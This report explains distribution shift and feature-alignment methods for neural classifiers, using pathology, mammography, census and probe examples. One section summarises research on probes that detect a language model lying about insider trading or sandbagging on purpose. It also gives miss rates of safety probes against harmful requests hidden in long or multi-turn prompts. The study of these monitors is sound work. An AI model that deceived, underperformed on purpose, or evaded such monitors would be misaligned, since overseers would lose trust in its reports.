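# Distribution shift in neural classifiers and the alignment of latent features

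## Domains, latent features and the kinds of shift

A neural classifier is a neural network that assigns each input, such as a photograph or product review, to one of a fixed set of classes. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the network is later used on, and it often reduces accuracy substantially. Latent-feature alignment methods try to remedy this without labels for the new data. They adjust the network so that its latent features, the numbers it computes internally, have similar distributions on the old and new data, in the hope that a decision rule fitted to the old data will also work on the new.

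### What a test score measures

Supervised training starts from labelled examples, each a pair (x, y) of an input and its correct class. A loss function scores how bad each prediction is, and training changes the network's weights to lower the average loss over the training set. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that this average is a substitute for the expected loss over the whole population of examples (the risk). Developers want the risk to be low but cannot collect the whole population, so they minimise the average over their sample (the empirical risk).

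Testing relies on sampling in the same way. Developers hold back some labelled examples, run the finished network on them and count how many it gets right. Suppose the network is right on 95% of 10,000 test examples. The standard error of that figure is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), about 0.2 percentage points, so accuracy on further examples from the same distribution very probably lies between 94.5% and 95.5%. This calculation assumes that the test and future examples are drawn independently from one distribution (they are "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). If the future examples come from a different distribution, the 95% is still a sound estimate of accuracy on the old one. A bigger test set from the old distribution would make that estimate more precise, but it wouldn't measure accuracy on the new distribution.

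### Encoder and head

A neural classifier can be split into an encoder and a head. The encoder (also called the "backbone" or "feature extractor") maps the input x to a vector z = g(x), whose entries are the latent features. The head h maps z to a class, so the whole classifier is h(g(x)). Heads are usually small. A common one computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. With two classes, this gives one flat boundary through the feature space. The encoder does the harder job of turning pixels or words into features that such a simple rule can classify well enough.

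Current systems for reading tissue slides make the split visible, because different people often build the two parts. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, compared seven models on the task of telling 14 kinds of tumour apart. Google had trained one of the encoders, Path Foundation, on 60 million small image tiles. Chai and colleagues put a classifier of their own on top, which weighted the feature vectors of a slide's tiles and combined them into one diagnosis. Two other encoders gave a single vector for a whole slide, and there plain logistic regression served as the head. (All seven models were less accurate on slides from a wide range of hospitals than on slides from the laboratory that had stained the training set.)

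### Source domain and target domain

A domain is a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) considers two domains. The labelled training data come from the source domain, and the classifier will be used on the target domain. The learning algorithm receives labelled examples from the source but only inputs from the target, and it has to produce a classifier with a low target risk, which here means the probability of misclassifying an input drawn from the target. This problem is called unsupervised domain adaptation because the target examples have no labels. The baseline for any such method is the source-only model, which developers train on the labelled source data and then use on the target without adapting it.

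Tumour detection at a new hospital is a useful example of distribution shift. When breast cancer spreads, it often reaches the lymph nodes, and pathologists look for it in thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in practice, includes a version of this task with slides from five hospitals. The slides come from a larger Dutch collection, documented in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*. Each input is a patch of 96 by 96 pixels, labelled positive if pathologists marked any pixel in its central 32-by-32 square as tumour (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021). The training set has 302,436 patches from three of the hospitals, and the test set has 85,054 from another.

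Adaptation is plausible here because hospitals accumulate unlabelled slides in their ordinary work, whereas labels require painstaking annotation by expert pathologists. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) therefore added 600,030 unlabelled patches from the test hospital. An algorithm can learn from these patches, for instance, that the new laboratory's staining protocol gives tissue a different range of colours. *WILDS* cites earlier work on similar data in which staining was the main source of variation between hospitals.

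### Three ways for the joint distribution to change

Write p(x, y) for the joint distribution of inputs and labels. It factorises in two equivalent ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

The joint distribution p(x, y) can be factorised as p(x)p(y | x), which means drawing a patch and then finding the probability that it shows a tumour. It can also be factorised as p(y)p(x | y), which means drawing a class and then a patch from that class. We write p_S for the source distribution and p_T for the target. Covariate shift occurs when p(x) differs between source and target but p(y | x) stays fixed, and label shift occurs when p(y) differs but p(x | y) stays fixed.

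In covariate shift, the frequencies of inputs change but the probability of each label for a given input does not: p_S(x) ≠ p_T(x), while p_S(y | x) = p_T(y | x). "Covariates" is the statistician's word for inputs, and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces the concept of covariate shift to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods that estimate class proportions, gives the example of a program that sorts tweets about a politician into favourable and unfavourable. After Twitter raised its limit from 140 characters to 280 in 2017, long tweets, which the program had not been trained on, became common, but a tweet with a given wording was as likely to be favourable as before.

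Label shift is the converse. The class proportions change but the inputs within each class do not: p_S(y) ≠ p_T(y), while p_S(x | y) = p_T(x | y). Diseases and symptoms are the usual example, because a disease produces much the same symptoms whether it is rare or common. It is tempting to think that p(y | x) must then stay fixed as well, but it doesn't. Suppose 80% of flu patients at a clinic have a fever and 10% of the other patients do. In winter, when 20% of all patients have flu, a patient with a fever has it with probability 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or 67%. In summer, with flu down to 2%, the same fever means flu with probability 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098), or 14%. Bayes' rule gives the general form:

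p_T(y | x) ∝ p_S(y | x) × p_T(y) / p_S(y)

The one exception is when the classes never overlap. The input then determines the label, so every p(y | x) is 0 or 1 and the correction changes nothing. In that case, a change in class proportions is both label shift and covariate shift.

In conditional shift, which many authors call concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels itself changes. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of American names for soft drinks, which vary by region. If the task is to name the drink in a photograph, the right answer for the same photograph depends on where the customer lives. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of adaptation methods, counts any difference in p(x | y) or in p(y | x) as conditional shift. Read literally, this definition would include label shift too, as the fever example shows. *Binary Quantification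 and Dataset Shift* has a narrower and more useful criterion, that both conditionals change, so neither carries over from source to target. It ranks this as the hardest shift to handle, and one that calls for new labels.

The definition of covariate shift compares p(y | x) in the two domains at the same x, so it assumes that the same x can occur in both. This assumption fails when a classifier is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then used on cartoons, because the source domain contains no cartoons. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that where the two domains do not overlap, the usual measure of how far p(y | x) has changed can take any value. They instead pair source inputs with nearby target inputs and compare the labels within each pair. They choose the pairing that moves the source distribution onto the target with the least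 total movement, with a small adjustment that makes the pairing unique. Other papers use the term more loosely. *PAS* (2026), on predicting target accuracy before adaptation, applies "covariate shift" to any difference between the two input distributions, even if p(y | x) also changes.

Real shifts usually combine several kinds. The wildlife photographs in *WILDS* differ from one automatic camera to the next in lighting, angle and vegetation, and also in how often each species appears. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) points out that image noise often changes the label probabilities as well as the inputs, because it makes images more ambiguous. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* gives the example of plankton surveys, where ecologists often group many species into a few broad classes. If one species multiplies,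 its class becomes more frequent and also changes in average appearance. This would have been plain label shift if the labels had named the species.

Factorizable joint shift is meant to cover mixtures of covariate shift and label shift. It assumes that the ratio p_T(x, y) / p_S(x, y) is a product of one factor that depends only on x and another that depends only on y. It reduces to covariate shift when the y factor is constant and to label shift when the x factor is constant. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies this definition partly because critics had found covariate shift and label shift alone insufficient for common adaptation tasks. Each of these definitions is an assumption about the data, and Lalou and colleagues note that the nature of the shift is often unknown in practice. The labelled training and test sets in the hospital benchmark contain equal numbers of tumour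 and normal patches, which removes a difference in class proportions that a real deployment could well have.

### A two-class example

Many of the arguments about alignment can be followed by hand using a small example. The encoder returns a single number z, and the source examples are split equally between classes A and B. In each class, z follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean is −1 for class A and +1 for class B. The head puts its boundary at 0 and predicts A below it and B above it.

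The head classifies a class A example correctly whenever z falls below 0. This boundary is (0 − (−1)) / 0.5 = 2 standard deviations above the class A mean, so the probability of a correct classification is Φ(2) = 0.977, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Class B is the mirror image and has the same accuracy, so overall source accuracy is also 97.7%. The remaining 2.3% of examples fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

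A boundary at 0 gives the highest accuracy on the source because the two class densities cross there. Dividing the density of class B by that of class A gives e^(8z), so with equal classes the probability of B given z is 1 / (1 + e^(−8z)), which is one half at z = 0. Moving the boundary to 0.25 raises accuracy on class A to Φ(2.5), or 99.4%, but lowers accuracy on class B to Φ(1.5), or 93.3%, for an average of 96.3%.

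Label shift leaves both bell curves where they are but enlarges one while shrinking the other. Covariate shift changes how often each value of z occurs but keeps the formula for the probability of class B, 1 / (1 + e^(−8z)). Conditional shift, measured on the feature, occurs if a new scanner adds 1 to every value of z, so that class A centres on 0 and class B on 2. An example with z = 0.5 then belongs to class B with probability 1.8%, compared with 98.2% in the source.

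The kind of shift depends on where it is measured. A pathologist might well give any particular image the same label at either hospital, in which case the shift measured on the images is covariate shift. But the encoder has produced the same number for a source image of one class and a target image of the other. The head receives only that number, so the relation between its input and the label can change from one hospital to the other. Chen and Xia state their theory for both raw inputs and learned features.

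Alignment changes the features to make their source and target distributions alike, while keeping the source classes easy to separate, and then uses the same head on both domains. For the new scanner, this would mean subtracting 1 from every target feature. One family of methods matches statistics of the features, such as their means and covariances. Another trains the encoder to increase the errors of a domain discriminator, an auxiliary classifier that predicts from the features which domain an example came from. *SuperCM* (2025) divides the field into these two families. A third family aligns the domains class by class, using the model's own predictions in place of the missing target labels. These methods are often presented as extensions of the first two, as in the survey passages of *Unveiling the Superior Paradigm* (2024), but this report treats them separately because only they need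 target predictions that are already mostly right.

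## How a trained classifier loses accuracy on a new domain

A classifier's weights stay fixed after training, so when accuracy falls on a new domain, the data must have changed. The change can lower accuracy in at least six ways, and many real drops involve several at once. Feature alignment can repair only some of these problems, so it matters which are present.

### Features slide across a fixed boundary

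When the new scanner adds 1 to every feature in the two-class example, the head's boundary at 0 cuts class A in half, so accuracy on class A is Φ(0) = 50%. Class B's mean moves further from the boundary, to 4 standard deviations above it, so accuracy on class B is Φ(4) = 99.997%. Overall accuracy falls from 97.7% to 75%, and almost every error is a class A example that the head assigns to class B.

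The classes are as far apart as before, and moving the boundary to 1 would bring accuracy back to 97.7%. Medical studies often measure how well scores separate the classes, regardless of where the boundary is, with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, a random B score minus a random A score follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.71, which gives an AUC of Φ(2.83) = 0.998. Adding 1 to every score doesn't change that difference, so a classifier can keep its AUC while losing more than 20 points of accuracy.

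Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, trained a network to detect breast cancer in mammograms. They chose its threshold on images from one manufacturer's scanner, at the point where sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) equalled specificity (the share of healthy images cleared), then tested it on scanners from three other manufacturers. The AUC stayed about the same on all three, but on one of them sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was only 0.295. The researchers remapped that scanner's scores to match the original scanner's distribution, without changing the order of the images, and the figure rose to 0.651.

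A licensed commercial cancer-detection program shows the same problem in more recent data. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran the program on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine. The program gives each case a score from 0 to 100. For cancers the screening radiologists had found, the median score was 75 on Siemens machines, 74 on GE machines and 28 on Philips machines. With a single threshold of 23, the program flagged 90.5% of cancers on Siemens and GE but 65.7% on Philips.

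Blum and colleagues tried a lower threshold of 16, the best value for the Philips machine, but sensitivity rose only to 77.1%. A lower threshold should have fixed the problem if the Philips scores had only shifted downwards, so the program was probably also worse at ranking Philips images. An executive of the company that makes the program told the researchers that its training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The evidence is thin because the Philips data contained only 35 cancers and the researchers chose and evaluated each threshold on the same cases.

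### Shortcuts that hold only in the source

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for some reason unrelated to the task. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) generalized the idea in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* and argued that many failures of deep learning come from relying on shortcuts. Training gives weight to any feature that lowers the average loss, whatever the reason it correlates with the label. A test set from the same source contains the same correlation, so the shortcut raises the test score too.

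The standard medical example is from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images had a pneumonia label, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. A network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals together, but 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone.

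The pooled AUC is higher because roughly three quarters of its comparisons pair a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who does not. A classifier can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital, which another network could do from the X-ray more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Recognising the hospital did not help on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana, where the pneumonia classifier's AUC was 0.815.

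Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation directly. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network scored higher on the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

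A test at another hospital doesn't always expose a shortcut. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* examined models whose developers had taken positive and negative X-rays from separate collections. Most of the models' performance came from shortcuts, and some of these shortcuts also worked on external data.

Much larger encoders have not removed the problem. Pathology foundation models, such as Path Foundation, learn from huge collections of tissue slides, mostly without labels. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises two evaluations of such models. De Jong and colleagues found that, for nine out of ten models, a classifier could identify a slide's medical centre from the model's features with 93–99% accuracy. Kömen and colleagues tested 20 models and found none fully robust to a change of centre, even after correcting both the stain colours and the features.

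Information about the hospital does harm only when a classifier's head gives it weight, which depends on the training labels. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) varied the correlation between centre and label, and balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) fell across models and datasets as the correlation grew stronger. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) compared 20 encoders and found that a robustness score computed from the features alone closely tracked how much classifiers built on those features used shortcuts. *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology* (Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues, 2026) reports that classifiers built on these encoders also often get worse in ordinary deployments when they move from one hospital to another.

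Video models can also learn shortcuts. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a language model that answers questions about video clips and was fine-tuned on one dataset. On a different dataset, the fine-tuning did not improve the model's accuracy, but its accuracy from the text alone, without the video, rose by 17.0 points. The model had learned regularities that link questions to answers, and on the new data it used these in place of some of the information it had previously drawn from the video.

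### Stored normalisation statistics no longer fit

Many image encoders contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale an internal value a to (a − μ) / σ. During training, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a over the current batch of examples. The layer also keeps running averages of both, and after training it uses these averages from the source domain to normalise every input.

Suppose the stored mean is 10 and the stored standard deviation is 4, and a new scanner raises the average of a from 10 to 14. The layer's output then centres on 1 instead of 0, the same shift as in the two-class example. If the scanner also doubles the spread of a, the output has a standard deviation of 2, but the later layers were trained on inputs with a standard deviation of 1. Deep encoders may have dozens of normalization layers, and a mismatch in one changes the inputs to the next.

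The accuracy lost to the mismatch between the stored μ and σ and the target inputs is difficult to isolate, because the same change in the images also affects the network in other ways. A direct test, which is also a remedy, is to recompute μ and σ from target inputs without changing any weights. The accuracy recovered is a fair estimate of how much the stored values had lowered it.

### Class proportions change

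Under label shift, a head can lose accuracy because its boundary suits the source proportions. If 90% of the source examples in the two-class example belong to class A, the best boundary is at ln(9) / 8 = 0.27 instead of 0, since an ambiguous example is more likely to be an A. With this boundary, the head is right on 99.5% of class A and 92.7% of class B, or 98.8% of source examples overall. If 90% of the target examples belong to class B, accuracy drops to 93.3% because most examples now come from the class the head classifies less accurately. Moving the boundary to −0.27 would restore 98.8%.

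A new domain can distort a classifier's predicted probabilities much more than it reduces accuracy. If pneumonia looked the same at Mount Sinai and NIH, then by Bayes' rule an X-ray with a 50% probability of pneumonia at Mount Sinai would have only a 2.3% probability at NIH. Zech and colleagues compared predicted probabilities with observed rates of pneumonia, where a slope of 1 means that the two rise at the same rate. The slope was 0.047 for a network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH, and 10.4 for one trained at NIH and tested at Mount Sinai. The difference in pneumonia rates would produce errors in these directions, but it may not fully explain them. The two hospitals used different programs to extract labels from radiologists' reports, so "pneumonia" may have meant slightly different things at each.

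### The relation between inputs and labels changes

Conditional shift can occur even if nobody has changed the definition of the label. It also arises when a variable that the classifier never receives has a different distribution in the target. Call that variable u. The relation the classifier learns is an average over it:

p(y | x) = Σ_u p(y | x, u) p(u | x)

Even if p(y | x, u) is the same everywhere, p(y | x) changes when p(u | x) does.

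In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on US census data from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. When they used it in Puerto Rico, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 71.4%. Adding each person's English ability to the inputs raised accuracy in Puerto Rico to 79.7% and left it almost unchanged in California, at 81.8%, so this one missing variable accounted for most of the drop.

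In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) deliberately created a similar case by leaving education out of the inputs to a classifier that predicts whether someone has a job. After training on data from West Virginia, the classifier was right 70% of the time there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. When education was added to the inputs, a new model trained only on West Virginia data reached 70% in Maryland. These classifiers were ensembles of decision trees trained on census data, but a neural network with the same inputs would lack the same information.

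Images are probably less prone to this problem. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that human labels for images are consistent across domains, so the shift is usually in the inputs, while tables of data leave out relevant variables. This is a reasonable generalisation about photographs of everyday objects, but it is less safe in medicine, where the label may depend on something outside the image. It also concerns raw inputs, and an encoder can discard information that was in the image, leaving the features without a variable that the pixels contained.

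### Inputs fall where the source had no data

The training loss is an average over source inputs, so it does not constrain the network's predictions in regions without any. Predictions there depend on how the learned function happens to extend beyond the source data.

Cai and colleagues trained an employment classifier only on people aged 25 or under. It was right 66% of the time on the general population, and adding data from all ages raised this to 73%. In a milder version, young people were overrepresented in the training data but older people were still included. That model reached 69% on the general population, and giving the older people more weight in training raised accuracy to 80% with no new data. Reweighting can help only if the training data includes some examples of the underrepresented group.

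### Lost information or a misplaced boundary

Whatever its cause, a drop in accuracy can arise in the encoder or the head. The encoder may produce target features that no longer separate the classes, or the features may still separate them but the head's boundary is in the wrong place. In the two-class example, the shift of +1 is a failure of the head, because a different boundary recovers all the lost accuracy. If the scanner had instead moved both classes to 0, no boundary could do better than 50%, and only a different encoder could improve accuracy.

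To test whether accuracy falls because the encoder's features lack the needed information or because the source head fails to use it, researchers can freeze the encoder, train a new head on its features for some labelled target examples, and measure accuracy on other labelled target examples. If the new head does well, the features contain the information and the source head failed to use it. If it does badly, the information is either missing or in a form that this type of head can't use. The new head is normally linear, because a very flexible one could learn much of the task by itself from the target labels. Since the test needs these labels, researchers working on unsupervised domain adaptation can use it to diagnose the problem but not to fix it.

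The test is convenient to apply to probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations (its internal values), so the language model acts as the encoder and the probe as the head. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes to detect deceptive answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. They averaged the activations at one layer over each answer and fitted a logistic regression to the averages.

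The source dataset gave the model a role with a reason to lie, and it contained 172 deceptive answers and 59 honest ones, excluding ambiguous answers. The three target datasets used different situations. In Insider Trading Report, the model acts as a trader and chooses whether to admit that it used inside information. In Insider Trading Confirm, it has already hidden its use of inside information and now has to confirm that it used none. In Sandbagging, it is told to do badly on certain tasks on purpose.

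| Target dataset | AUC, probe trained on source | AUC, probe trained on target |
|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider Trading Confirm | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The target-trained probes did much better than the source-trained ones despite receiving less information. Their inputs included only the 100 directions along which the source activations varied most (the leading principal components). Most of the information a linear head needs was therefore present in the activations. A uniform shift in the scores can't explain the gap, because it would not change the AUC. The source-trained probes must have put their weight on the wrong features.

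Yoo and Skapars found further evidence for this. They used target labels to pick an average of 8 to 15 of the 100 directions, but fitted the probe's weights only on source data. The resulting probe had an AUC of 0.929 on Insider Trading Report and 0.832 on Sandbagging, close to the target-trained probes. The directions with the largest weights in the original source probe transferred no better than the full set. Many of them seemed to track surface features such as an explicit "No" or an assertive style, which suggests that the source probe relied on a shortcut. The study covers one language model and one small source dataset. It also standardised the target activations with source statistics, so the mismatch described earlier may account for some of the drop in performance.

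Probes in commercial use have had similar problems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for flagging requests for help with cyberattacks. The tests used short prompts of under 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and long prompts, typically hundreds of thousands of tokens, that hid a harmful request among software code. Another test used conversations that turned malicious over several turns. The table gives the share of attacks that each classifier missed.

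| Classifier | Short prompts | Long prompts | Multi-turn conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| Rolling attention probe, no long prompts in training | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

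The linear probe averages a score over all tokens, so a harmful request of 50 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 gets a weight of 1 in 18,000 and the average falls below the threshold. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but it failed almost as badly when its training data had no long prompts. Adding long prompts to that data cut its miss rate from 87.9% to 1.3% but took 22 times as much training compute. The rolling attention probe, which scores small windows of text and keeps the highest score, got most of the same benefit from training on short prompts alone. All of the probes read activations from the same language model, so the failure on long prompts came from the probe heads.

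The probes missed far more attacks in multi-turn conversations than in short prompts. This is harder to diagnose because the training data included multi-turn conversations. Kramár and colleagues chose every threshold on short prompts, which may have contributed to the missed attacks. One variant missed only 2.7% of multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged 70.5% of the harmless multi-turn conversations.

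Features can also move a long way without much loss of accuracy. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) kept the task fixed and changed the encoder. He trained probes to detect harmful requests on four language models, then applied them unchanged to later models that developers had trained from those four. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A linear probe responds only to movement along its own weight vector, and much of the rotation was into other directions. AUC does not detect a shift of all the scores together, so accuracy at a fixed threshold might have fallen more. The size of a shift in feature space is thus a poor guide to how much accuracy a classifier loses.

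### Dividing a drop among kinds of shift

Where some labelled target examples exist, it is possible to estimate how much of a drop comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed relation between inputs and labels. Because the two relations are comparable only at inputs that occur in both domains, Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution that is concentrated on such inputs:

q(x) ∝ p_S(x) p_T(x) / (p_S(x) + p_T(x))

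Let e_S(x) be the classifier's error rate at input x under the source relation, and e_T(x) its error rate there under the target relation. The total rise in error is then the sum of three differences:

1. average of e_S over q, minus average of e_S over p_S (common inputs are harder than typical source inputs)
2. average of e_T over q, minus average of e_S over q (the relation to the labels has changed)
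3. average of e_T over p_T, minus average of e_T over q (target inputs that were rare or absent in the source are harder)

There are no samples from q, so the method reweights the samples from p_S and p_T. An auxiliary classifier estimates the probability that an input came from the target. If the source and target samples are the same size, the method weights each source example by that probability and each target example by the probability that it came from the source.

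For example, if the source is 80% young people and 20% old, and the target is the reverse, then q is an even split. Suppose the classifier errs on 10% of the young in both domains, but on 30% of the old in the source and 40% in the target. Its overall error is 14% on the source and 34% on the target. Averaging the source error rates over q gives 20%, and averaging the target rates gives 25%. The 20-point rise therefore consists of 6 points from shifting the age mix from the source to q, 5 points from the change in error rates, and 9 points from shifting the mix from q to the target.

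If the relation to the labels had stayed the same, the last term would have been 6 points instead of 9. The term is supposed to measure changed inputs, but 3 of its points come from the changed relation. The three terms always add up to the total, but how the total is divided among them depends on the choice of q and the order of the steps.

Liu and colleagues applied this method to tabular data. They found 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy dropped by more than 8 points. In 87.2% of these pairs, a changed relation between inputs and labels accounted for over half of the drop. The following table shows eight settings they studied in detail. The last column gives R², which measures how well a straight line predicts target accuracy from source accuracy across thousands of model configurations.

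| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed label relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.501 |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
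| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

We can break down the drop in accuracy in the same way using features instead of inputs. Cai and colleagues did this for classifiers of satellite images, where the target images were more recent than the source images and came from a different mix of regions. For a model trained only on source images, most of the drop came from changes in how often different features occurred. Training against a domain discriminator reduced that part, as intended, but the part due to a changed relation between features and labels grew. The adapted model was no more accurate on the target images than the source-only model.

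### Source and target accuracy often rise together

Despite these causes, accuracy on the source is a good predictor of accuracy on the target for many image datasets. *Accuracy on the Line* reports results for more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, each trained on one distribution and tested on another. It plots target accuracy against source accuracy after applying Φ⁻¹ to both. In the two-class example, this transformation turns an accuracy of 97.7% back into 2, the number of standard deviations between each class mean and the boundary.

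On these axes the models fell close to a straight line. R² was 0.997 across 1,060 models for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a later set that researchers collected in nearly the same way. For satellite images from later years, it was 0.984. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of source data only moved it along the line. The line lay below the diagonal in these cases, so every model lost accuracy on the target, but the models that were more accurate on the source were also more accurate on the target.

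The pattern has important exceptions. In the census and traffic data of Liu and colleagues, the line fitted well only where changes in the inputs caused most of the drop in accuracy. Where a change in the relation between inputs and labels accounted for more than half of the drop, R² never exceeded 0.511, although it did not fall steadily as that share grew. Adding certain kinds of artificial noise to CIFAR-10 images also broke the pattern.

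The hospital benchmark is another exception. Among models with 95% accuracy on the source hospitals, accuracy on the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance for this task, to 95%, so source accuracy was no help in choosing among them. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Strong data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, only reduced it.

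## What unlabelled target data can and cannot reveal

Unlabelled target examples show how often each kind of input occurs in the new domain. They give no direct evidence about which label goes with which input, so any conclusion about target accuracy needs an assumption that connects inputs to labels. Learning theory gives an upper bound on target error, but one term in the bound depends on target labels. Theorists have also proved that no algorithm can avoid assuming something about that term.

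### A bound on target error

The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers problems with two classes and a fixed family of classifiers, such as all thresholds on one feature or all networks with a given architecture. For every classifier h in the family,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of h on the source and the target. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family could reach. It is small when one classifier in the family works well in both domains, even if nobody knows which one.

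The divergence d(S, T) measures, without using labels, how different the source and target inputs are with respect to the classifiers in the family. Any two of these classifiers disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs. A simpler bound uses the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any set of inputs, but no finite sample is enough to estimate that quantity for arbitrary distributions, and it includes differences that could never affect a classifier in the family.

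The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier that achieves the joint error λ.

1. If h is wrong about a target input, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of the divergence, h and h* disagree on the target at most ½ d(S, T) more often than on the source.
3. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

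Adding these up gives the bound, because ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) is λ.

All three terms are easy to compute for the two-class example with the scanner that adds 1 to every feature. The source error is 2.3%. Two thresholds disagree only on the values between them, so half the divergence is the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any interval. The difference is largest for the interval below −0.5, which contains 42.1% of source features and 7.9% of target features, so this term is 34.2%. The threshold with the lowest joint error is 0.5, which misclassifies 8.0% of examples in each domain, so λ is 16.0%. The bound is therefore 52.5%. The bound holds, since the actual target error is 25%, but it is higher than the 50% error of random guessing.

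If the developers subtract 1 from every target feature, the divergence drops to 0 and λ drops to 4.6%. The bound is then 6.8%, and the actual error is 2.3%.

### Estimating the terms

Held-out source examples give the source error. For the divergence, Ben-David and colleagues train a domain discriminator on equal numbers of source and target inputs. If its error rate is e, the estimate is

2(1 − 2e)

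Later papers call this the proxy A-distance. A discriminator at chance (e = 50%) gives 0, one with 10% error gives 2(1 − 0.2) = 1.6, and a perfect one gives 2. The formula, 2(1 − 2e), is twice the difference between the share of target inputs that the discriminator assigns to the target and the share of source inputs that it wrongly assigns there. In the two-class example, the best threshold for telling the domains apart is −0.5. Its error rate is 32.9%, which gives a distance of 0.684, twice the 34.2 points above.

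Real domains are often much further apart. Zech and colleagues' network identified which hospital a chest X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, which corresponds to a distance of nearly 2. Half of that distance is nearly 1, which puts the bound on error at about 100%, too high to rule anything out.

The estimate is also optimistic, because a better discriminator than the trained one may exist, and finding the best linear discriminator is computationally intractable in general. In addition, the bound concerns disagreements between pairs of classifiers, which can differ more between domains than any single classifier's output does. The full theorem adds a term for the limited number of unlabelled examples. For a linear classifier on 1,600 word counts and 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each domain, that term alone is about 9.7, although an error rate can't exceed 1.

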